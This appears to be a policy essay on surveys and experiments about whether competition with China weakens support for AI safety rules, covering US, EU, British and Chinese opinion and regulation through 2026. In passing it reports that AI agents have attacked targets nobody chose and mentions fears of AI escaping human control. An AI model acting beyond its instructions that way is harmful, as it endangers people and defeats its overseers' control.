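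The war-risk and common-humanity texts shared the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and differed only in the closing quotation, yet the common-humanity text had almost no effect on support for military investment. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, but so may chance. The researchers compared three texts on two statements, which makes six tests. Even if none of the texts had any effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one test would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is plausible, but someone should repeat it before anyone bases a campaign on it.

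#### Two goals at once

The more robust finding is that people didn't treat investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, which means that support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. Both statements mentioned a downside, so respondents weren't unaware that there was one.

The correlation was still very weak, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk text. GovAI concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race need to explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely. In 2018, many Americans already accepted the mix of competition and cooperation that some politicians want, as Trump did when he agreed to an AI incident channel with Beijing while keeping chip controls.

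The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the competition frame. First, all participants had already read about an arms race with China, including the group that read nothing else, so the nationalist text had less to add. Second, neither statement concerned rules for AI companies, so someone could want both a bigger military budget for AI and strict safety tests for chatbots.

### Warnings work better than promises

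A May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans tested the risk frame more directly. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, another read an article of similar length on its dangers, and a third read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, policing and schools. In the section on schools, for example, the first article described the prospect of personalized teaching, and the second described the risk that students might never learn to write.

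The article about dangers lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.4. Reading about the dangers increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and reading about the benefits didn't measurably reduce it.

It was easier to change what people thought of AI than what they wanted the government to do about it. Support for regulation shifted by about 4 percent of the scale's length, nearly the same as the effect of the war-risk text in 2018. A shift that size hardly matters for a proposal that 80 percent of people support, but it could turn a minority into a majority when opinion is evenly split, as it was when Politico asked about slowing down and falling behind.

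These results may overstate how much an article affects people in ordinary life, where they skim the news, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The rule also applied only to the two groups given an article, so those groups may have ended up with more patient people than the third. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both groups.

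In another experiment, however, people who read that AI could help the environment did become less supportive of regulating it. Neither experiment used the China argument, and people who don't care much about personalized teaching may care a great deal about a hostile government overtaking their own in AI.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested policy content rather than messages. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposal to see which ones affect people's choices.

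Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these two features mattered about a quarter as much.

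The 12 points understate the preference somewhat. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other pairs, people chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. That is a clear majority, but smaller than in most American polls on safety rules, perhaps because respondents had to give up a specific alternative and because the innovation proposals were also a form of regulation.

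The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the effect was too small to rule out chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favored international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are protecting their country's competitive position. That explanation fits the pattern, but it isn't an experimental result, because the researchers randomly assigned the features of the proposals, not the respondents' nationalities.

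The same caution applies to differences between individuals. People who saw AI as risky cared more about safety, and an elite group of highly educated, high-earning people in professional or managerial jobs cared somewhat less about it. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of the three choices.

None of the proposals mentioned a rival country. The experiment came closest to the competition frame in its section on warfare, where respondents first read that AI could bring an advantage on the battlefield and were warned about its risks. They preferred safety in warfare about as strongly as they did in the workplace.

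### A test on state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested a story about China against a story about harm on state legislators. They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and others received only a description of the think tank. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

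According to The Living Library, a website that published an account of the study, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

Stories increased engagement by 34 percent, and expert information increased it by 28 percent. These are relative increases, like GovAI's 27 percent. If one office in 20 would have responded to a plain email, a 34 percent increase would mean that about one in 15 responded. Economic and ethical versions of the message worked equally well, and the Schiffs write in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this was true regardless of party.

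This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire in one respect, because the offices were doing their normal work and chose whether to respond. It counts against the idea that politicians pay attention to AI only when someone mentions China. But a click shows only that someone was interested, and an aide may open a story about China because she plans to argue against it. A wrongful arrest is also a very different risk from AI escaping human control.

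### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether the China argument reduces support for AI safety rules. This is surprising, since opponents of regulation have used the argument for years and a test would be fairly cheap.

The closest evidence is a small pilot study about foreign technology in Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences*. They described a popular new technology to 199 Americans, varying how advanced it was and who owned it, and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. People were less willing to encourage foreign technology, with average scores between 2.6 and 3.2, compared with 3.5 for domestic technology.

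If larger studies confirm this, talk of competition could increase support for government restrictions on a rival's products. Lighter rules for American companies are a different policy, though politicians often ask for both in the same speech. People may also act differently from how they answer researchers. RAND points out that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after the release of R1.

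In a better experiment, all respondents would give their views on the same rule, such as mandatory safety tests before a model's release. One random group would read that the rule might let China catch up, a second would read that AI might escape human control without the rule, a third would read both arguments, and a fourth would read neither. The third group would matter most because voters usually hear both arguments.

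### Would the effects last?

In both message experiments, people answered questions soon after reading the text. Some framing effects last longer. In a Chinese experiment on other political issues, government television segments still affected viewers' opinions 48 hours later. But an election campaign lasts much longer than two days and gives the other side time to reply.

Repetition could make a frame more powerful than any single text. Americans have heard about a race with China for years, and one more paragraph may do little because the argument has already persuaded the people it can. A survey experiment measures only the effect of that extra paragraph, so a weak result is compatible with the frame having had a large effect over a decade.

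The 2018 results also date from a time when few Americans had used anything like ChatGPT, and about 13 percent answered "don't know" to each of the arms-race statements. People who have used a technology may hold firmer opinions that a short text can't easily change. But a warning about uncontrolled AI may be more persuasive now that AI agents have attacked targets nobody chose.

Some attitudes toward AI have stayed fairly stable. In a 2018 GovAI survey, 84 percent of respondents agreed that AI "requires careful management", which is close to the support for independent safety standards in 2026. Americans also tended to rate China's AI research above their own long before DeepSeek. In the 2018 survey, 53 percent called China's research above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent said the same of America's. But even if attitudes are stable, the same messages may no longer work.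 The only text that had a clear effect in 2018 quoted Elon Musk, whom it introduced as the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He has since become a political figure, so an exact repeat of the experiment would partly measure what people think of him.

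## What surveys of officials and experts show

The Schiffs' experiment showed which messages about AI caught state legislators' attention, but not what the legislators thought. In December 2021 the Schiffs emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices replied, slightly under 2 percent, though they came from 44 states.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked legislators a question that came close to the dispute over China. It asked whether it was more pressing to keep the United States "the global leader in AI research and innovation" or to make sure that AI respects human rights and ethical values. The results section gives no percentages for this question. A wider analysis that included the answers found that legislators differed mainly in how they weighed innovation against ethics and regulation, and that party had little to do with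 this difference.

Even a full set of answers would leave the main question open, because the researchers didn't mention China or suggest that ethical rules might make the United States lose its lead. No published survey seems to have asked members of Congress, state legislators or foreign-policy specialists whether they would accept stricter AI rules if China might then take the lead. Existing surveys cover related questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI at all.

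### State and local officials

Of the state legislators who replied, 96 percent agreed that AI should be carefully managed, and 65 percent wanted to start regulating it immediately. The parties agreed on general worries but not on what the government should do about them.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
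| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of AI in policing outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The first result is partly due to the question's wording, because the alternative answer, that any risks "will not be too difficult to address", sounds complacent. The parties differed most on weapons, where the question set national security against the danger of a reckless arms race. This was also the question most closely related to rivalry between countries.

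The low response rate matters if people who worry about AI were more likely to reply. Suppose half of all legislators considered AI's risks a major concern, and 2.5 percent of them replied, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The overall response rate would be 1.75 percent, as it was in this survey, and 71 percent of the replies would come from worried legislators, close to the actual 73 percent. Nothing shows that this happened, but we can't rule it out. The sample resembled state legislators in sex and experience, though Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, but those traits are weak evidence of interest in AI. Aides may also have written some of the replies, since the researchers allowed them to answer.

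Votes from the same period show that a legislator could sincerely tell a researcher that AI's ethical risks worried him and still vote against a bill to reduce them. In 2019, Idaho's legislators unanimously passed a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, but only after its supporters dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and settled for letting the public inspect it. Two years later, Colorado's legislators split along party lines over a bill against discrimination by AI in insurance pricing.

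Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a small, anonymous poll from March 2026, answered by 40 of the state's 132 legislators. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation and 7 percent state regulation. Among Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 40 percent state regulation and 8 percent none. These percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so only one Democrat wanted state regulation. Still, only about seven Republicans wanted federal regulation, at a time when a Republican president was trying to override state AI laws. State legislators have an obvious reason to defend their own powers.

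*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports larger surveys, of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, far more than chance would explain. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the most likely cause, though a survey can't prove it. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but Republican support also rose.

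*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) reports an earlier survey of 690 local officials about uses of AI. Officials in both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters, for example. Neither study covered people with any power over chip exports or frontier models, and a county commissioner who favors regulation may be thinking of facial recognition cameras instead.

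### Congress and the British Parliament

Most surveys of Congress poll staff rather than members. In Punchbowl News' 2023 survey of senior aides, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 63 percent said it was important to the member they worked for that Congress prioritize legislation to reduce AI's potential risks, and 14 percent said it was unimportant. Majorities in both parties' offices said it was important, with 55 percent in Republican offices and 71 percent in Democratic ones.

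The same aides predicted which laws Congress would pass that year. Forty-three percent thought a law on competition with China was likely, and 13 percent thought AI regulation was. These predictions don't measure how much Congress cared about each issue, because an aide can want AI rules and still expect them to fail, and a law on competition with China may have nothing to do with AI.

Predictions can also be wrong. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition*, 58 percent of 85 senior aides thought Congress was unlikely to pass limits on semiconductor exports in 2026, and 23 percent thought it likely. A year later, negotiators put such limits into the final text of the defense bill. In the same survey, 25 percent of aides expected Congress to override state AI rules (38 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats).

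In another survey, reported in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57 percent of congressional aides favored a combination of federal and state AI rules and 37 percent favored federal rules alone. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers, although Republican leaders had recently tried to pass a law overriding the states. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) quotes the more popular option as a "reasonable combination". If aides saw that phrase, the word "reasonable" probably attracted some of them.

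HillFaith also reported that 86 percent of aides wanted the government rather than private industry to regulate AI, with 96 percent in Democratic offices and 77 percent in Republican ones. Neither of its articles gives a sample size. The question offered only two choices, so an aide who wanted one short federal law and an aide who wanted to license every large model would have given the same answer.

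The largest survey, Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), is also the hardest to interpret. It covers 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, surveyed between February and April 2026. Fifty-one percent ranked AI among their top three issues, more than any other issue, while 10 percent chose business relations with China.

This doesn't show that AI risk matters more to them than competition with China. Respondents could have chosen "artificial intelligence" because they worried about DeepSeek or because they feared superintelligence. Business relations with China are also a narrower subject than competition for technological leadership. Penta, a consultancy, included cryptocurrency, nicotine and plastic packaging in its list but left out national security and the general cost of living.

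YouGov surveyed more than 100 of the 650 British MPs about AI in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals, but didn't ask about an AI race. The government was then planning to leave AI to existing regulators. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that only 6 percent of the MPs surveyed thought those regulators had the skills for it, with almost no difference between Conservatives and Labour. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) adds that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Many of the survey's other answers therefore came from MPs who didn't feel they understood AI's effects.

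### AI experts

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults the same questions. It found the experts through AI conferences, and published the results in April 2025 in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

The experts were far more hopeful than the public. Fifty-six percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Forty-seven percent of experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of the public.

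But experts and the public hardly differed on regulation. Fifty-six percent of experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Evidently, people can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. Pew surveyed the experts before DeepSeek released R1 and before AI began to speed up its own development, and it didn't ask them to choose between safety and a lead over China.

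### Students at two Chinese universities

Outsiders can't easily survey Chinese officials about AI, so two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students instead. They collected 1,028 replies between 18 and 20 April 2024 from students at Peking and Tsinghua, the country's most prestigious universities, whose graduates often become influential.

Among the students, 85.3 percent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. A smaller majority, 60.7 percent, disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7 percent agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have thought AI would be unsafe even with cooperation. But 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 43 percent opposed a six-month pause on large AI systems, compared with 35 percent who supported it.

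They were less worried about extinction. When asked to rank five possible causes of it, they put AI that pursues the wrong goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking doesn't prove that China's future leaders lack the West's fears. The two groups differed more clearly over a pause, which 51 percent of Americans supported in a Rethink Priorities poll.

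Students' views are a weak guide to what officials think. Most students will never become officials, and those who do will first spend decades in institutions that reward some opinions and punish others. Officials also see secret information and have to please their superiors. The researchers recruited through online forums at the two universities, which not every student uses. They paid participants through WeChat, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous, and "the government should regulate" is a safe thing to say in China. The survey is better evidence that educated young Chinese people could accept AI rules and cooperation than of what the Chinese government would agree to.

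### Do leaders misjudge voters?

Polls of the public don't show what leaders think. Jones saw a "disconnect" between how people in power had approached the AI race and how voters felt about it, and Lundgren and Tallberg think current approaches to governing AI are often "out of sync with public preferences". Both compared the public's opinions with what leaders did, so the gaps they found don't necessarily mean that leaders are out of touch. A senator might know exactly what voters want and disagree with them, or agree with them but give in to his party or donors.

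Aides seem to have been right that AI matters little in elections. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. Six percent chose AI or data centers, 23 percent national security or foreign policy, and 93 percent inflation and the cost of living. Voters put AI last among 13 issues that September. The aides may have underrated data centers as a local issue, since voters sided against data centers in most of November's ballot measures on them.

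To test whether leaders know what voters think about AI policy, a researcher could ask members of Congress what share of their voters would accept stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead to China, and then ask the voters, but nobody seems to have done this.

Apart from Pew's survey, few questions put to leaders and the public are similar enough to compare. One near match concerns careful management of AI, which 96 percent of the state legislators supported in the winter of 2021–22, as did more than eight in ten Americans in 2018. The difference could come from the three years between the surveys or from which legislators replied. Either way, the results don't suggest that the legislators were less cautious than their voters.

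### Why these surveys are few and small

Congress has only 535 voting members, so a sample of 100 would need almost one in five of them. Members are busy, they get many such requests, and an embarrassing answer could leak. So researchers turn to aides, state legislators and local officials, who are easier to reach but have less power over national policy. When 85 aides reply, chance can move a result by about 11 percentage points in either direction, and by about 15 points within each party. News outlets and consultancies can afford to keep asking, but their readers and clients mostly want to know what Congress will do, which is probably why so many survey questions are about predictions.

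Officials may also answer anonymous surveys differently from how they speak in public. A Republican aide who wants states to keep some power over AI can tell a pollster so without angering the White House, but her boss would start a fight by saying it in a speech. A Democrat who doubts safety rules might be just as reluctant to say so publicly. Politicians may talk about China more in speeches than in confidential surveys because the subject persuades audiences.

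Anonymous answers don't necessarily predict what officials will do any better, though. Agreeing in a survey that AI needs careful management carries no political risk, whereas voting for a safety bill can bring a television campaign accusing the legislator of helping China. Votes also depend on bargains that surveys don't cover. Even an honest answer from Ted Cruz about what he wanted would not have predicted his vote to delete his own moratorium on state AI laws.

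## The same dispute in the European Union, Britain and China

American politicians who resist AI rules often say that the rules would benefit China. If rivalry with China were the only source of the conflict between competitiveness and safety, the conflict should be weak in the European Union and Britain, which aren't trying to beat China to AGI. Looking at China itself also tests another American claim, that China will not regulate AI.

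### What governments mean by "safety"

Governments describe the dangers of AI in similar words but may mean different things by them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official documents from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In each set of texts, they recorded which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 terms. They then scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they always appear together.

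| Texts | Terms closest to "safety" | Top score | How often the top term appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health, security | 0.52 | 83 times |
| United States | robustness, reliability | 0.38 | once |
| China | stability, evaluation, rights and interests | 0.24 | about 9 times |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, like a medical device. American officials treat it as an engineering system that should work reliably, and Chinese officials treat it as part of the social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can cover a faulty model or a threat to the state. If American and Chinese negotiators both promise "AI safety", they may be promising different things.

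The European result is the firmest. The main American finding depends on a single use of "robustness", which scored high because it happened to be near "safety". A term that occurs once falls into 15 windows, and "robustness" falls into exactly 15 in the American texts. The table's last column comes partly from the study's counts of these windows.

The Chinese ranking is also unreliable. "Stability" ranks above "rights and interests" only because it occurs more often. "Rights and interests" always appears near *anquan*, while "stability" sometimes appears without it nearby. So the figures don't show that Chinese officials connect security more closely with order than with people's rights.

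The study is also a poor test of the competition frame, because Guo and Zhang did not measure how often governments mention rivals or leadership. They still argue that the different meanings of safety undermine explanations based on competition between powers, but two governments can define safety differently and compete for the same chips. They are more careful about enforcement, and accept that officials may not do what their policy documents describe.

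### Europe's feared competitor

The AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, is the most ambitious law based on the risk frame. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes its four tiers. The Act bans some uses of AI. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, policing or the courts, must assess them, document how they work and arrange human oversight before selling them. A third group must meet transparency rules, and everything else faces few duties. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, which become stricter above 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

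The law is less strict than this suggests. Legal scholars cited by Levy and Perl complain that most providers certify their own systems. Governments also exempted national security uses after pressure from member states led by France, according to Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025).

European leaders had a competitive motive for regulating too. Companies that want to sell in the EU's large market often adopt its standards elsewhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Csernatoni calls the EU's firm line on regulation a geopolitical strategy as well as a way to protect people.

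A month after the AI Act took effect, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which the European Commission had asked him to write. The report described European manufacturers under pressure from China and a European technology sector falling behind that of the United States. Chinese companies competed directly with euro-area exporters in almost 40 percent of sectors, up from 25 percent in 2002. The US share of global tech revenue rose from 30 to 38 percent between 2013 and 2023, while the EU's fell from 22 to 18 percent.

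The main competitor in AI was therefore the United States. Csernatoni cites figures from the report showing that 73 percent of foundation models (large models on which developers build other products) since 2017 had come from the United States and 15 percent from China.

Draghi blamed regulation for part of the problem. He counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators (The Next Web, 2024). According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the aims of the AI Act and the EU's data protection law but thought their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI companies. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

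#### The Digital Omnibus

The EU granted much of that pause in July 2026, in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The new date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to ComplexDiscovery.

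The EU's lawmakers gave a practical explanation in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They wrote that technical standards and national inspection systems were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that they also wanted to "enhance competitiveness and innovation". *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, quoted a minister from Cyprus who called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union". The announcement listed Draghi's report among the reasons for simplifying EU law but named no rival country.

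Late standards were a good reason for delay in any case, because companies can't easily follow unfinished technical instructions, so we can't treat the whole postponement as a victory for the competition frame. In the same law, the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Trump's order against state AI laws had a similar exception for child safety. In both the EU and the United States, politicians who wanted lighter rules for industry still found it easy to support protection against harms that voters could picture.

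Csernatoni thinks deregulation misses Europe's real problems, which are scarce money, divided national markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. European AI companies raised $8 billion in venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold almost 70 percent of Europe's cloud computing market. The investment figures don't show why European companies raise less, and Csernatoni concedes that a reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts investors off.

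The European Union worries about losing a technology race without treating China as the main opponent. American rivalry with China still affects it indirectly, because European companies face less regulated American competitors when Washington loosens rules to stay ahead of China. China has also put pressure on Europe by restricting access to rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The Brussels Times' *When EU simplification becomes deregulation* lists these restrictions, the war in Ukraine and doubts about American security guarantees as reasons Brussels felt it had to look competitive quickly.

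The stakes also differ. Draghi worried about slow growth and dependence on others, whereas many Americans fear that a hostile government will gain a decisive military advantage. The European argument can justify simpler paperwork or a delay, but it is a much weaker reason to accept a catastrophic risk.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, to test the most capable models. The summits that followed moved away from safety. South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in May 2024. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

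Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, a clear reference to China, but much of his speech was about Europe. He objected to European rules that burdened American technology companies and said excessive regulation could kill the industry. Csernatoni writes that this warning, along with American tariffs and the change in policy on Ukraine, left the EU "in a state of disbelief".

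About 60 countries and organizations, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security risks, whereas Vance complained that governments worried too much about risk. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Trump, which the government denied.

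Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time and presented both steps as part of its plan for economic growth.

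The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. Britain dropped some present-day harms from it but kept the catastrophic ones. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million alignment research program, and alignment is central to the fear of losing control of AI. The Trump administration went further with its own AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

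Britain turned towards growth because its government wanted investment, much of it from American companies, and good relations with Washington. Beating China had little to do with it. Public demand doesn't explain the change either. An article in Social Europe on a nine-country survey reported that people in both the English-speaking countries and continental Europe wanted rules. The English-speaking publics had mostly decided that AI was harmful, while people on the continent were still undecided.

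### China's rules

Chinese leaders treat development and security as a single task. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says Western governments present AI as a threat to manage, while China presents it as a national mission. It quotes the aim in China's 2017 plan of using AI to strengthen "national competitiveness" and national defense. But this contrast is oversimplified, because China had binding rules for AI before the EU did.

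Levy and Perl identify three main sets of rules:

- Since 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms have had to file information about them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They may not use them to manipulate public opinion.
- Since January 2023, companies that offer tools for making synthetic images, audio and video have had to verify users' identities and label the results.
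- Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the public have had to follow "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

Chinese officials faced the same conflict as Western ones when they wrote the third set of rules. They wanted control over chatbots, but they also wanted Chinese companies to be able to build them. Their draft of April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could do. The final version only required providers to take effective steps to improve the data, and it added a commitment to give equal weight to development and security.

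#### Do these rules answer the American argument?

China does regulate AI, and in some ways it regulates its developers more heavily than Washington does, since Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. A Chinese company may have to submit a chatbot for assessment before releasing it to the public, whereas an American company can usually release one without federal approval.

The most common reply is that the rules mainly serve political control. Levy and Perl partly support this, writing that Chinese regulators classify risk mostly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, while the EU looks at harm to individual rights. Testing whether a chatbot criticizes the Communist Party does not stop it from helping someone build a weapon.

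China's AI rules also serve purposes other than control. Labels on synthetic video help people recognize fraud as well as political satire. The rules have also given regulators a register of AI services, a testing process and the power to block a release. Officials could use these tools against more dangerous capabilities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI, though it is guidance and not law.

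A stronger reply is that the generative AI measures apply to services for the public and exempt research and development that a company keeps to itself. A Chinese lab could therefore train a far more capable model without breaking them. American opponents of regulation mostly fear that China would keep improving its frontier models while American developers slowed down, and rules for public chatbots don't remove that fear. The rules show that Beijing will burden its companies somewhat for the sake of security, but not that it would accept slower AI development.

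#### The proposed export controls

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, three weeks after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Some of the 23 involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

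Like Biden's licenses for model weights, these controls could serve both competition and safety. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology that developers have already published as open source or in papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemptions suggest that Beijing, like Washington with its chips, wants to spread some of its technology and restrict the rest.

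The proposal is better evidence of rivalry than of restraint in developing AI, because the controls AsiaOne describes would limit where Chinese technology goes but not how powerful it may become.

### Who the world thinks is ahead

European leaders do not worry mostly about China, although their citizens tend to think it is ahead of the United States in AI. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. In 11 of them, more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam, according to Futurism. Only 23 percent of Germans put the United States ahead, as Chen (2026) reported in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. Draghi's figures on models and investment, however, showed the United States ahead.

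The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes "a clear majority" for China in the 11 countries. That may be too strong, since Chen puts China's share in Canada, Britain and France at 40 percent or more, and some people had no opinion.

Among Americans, 51 percent told Public First that their own country was ahead and 24 percent chose China. In Pew Research Center's survey the same month, 12 percent chose the United States and 36 percent chose China. Pew let people answer that the two countries were about level. Public First apparently didn't, since its American answers for the United States, China and "don't know" add up to 100 percent. That explains only part of the gap, because even if everyone who told Pew the countries were level had chosen the United States, the American share would have risen only to 30 percent. Americans' views on who is winning seem to depend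 heavily on how a pollster asks, so the results from the other 14 countries call for caution too.

Believing that China leads didn't make people trust its models. Public First measured net trust, or trust minus distrust, at +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country, which suggests that many people would prefer not to depend on either the United States or China. According to GZERO Media, just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named geopolitical rivalries. But some of them may have been worried about a rival country's AI, so the ranking doesn't cleanly separate concern about risk from concern about competition.

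China does better in polls about regulation. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among those who trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI responsibly, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Public First polled none of those four countries, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. Someone can also expect Beijing to control its AI companies without trusting a Chinese chatbot with their data.
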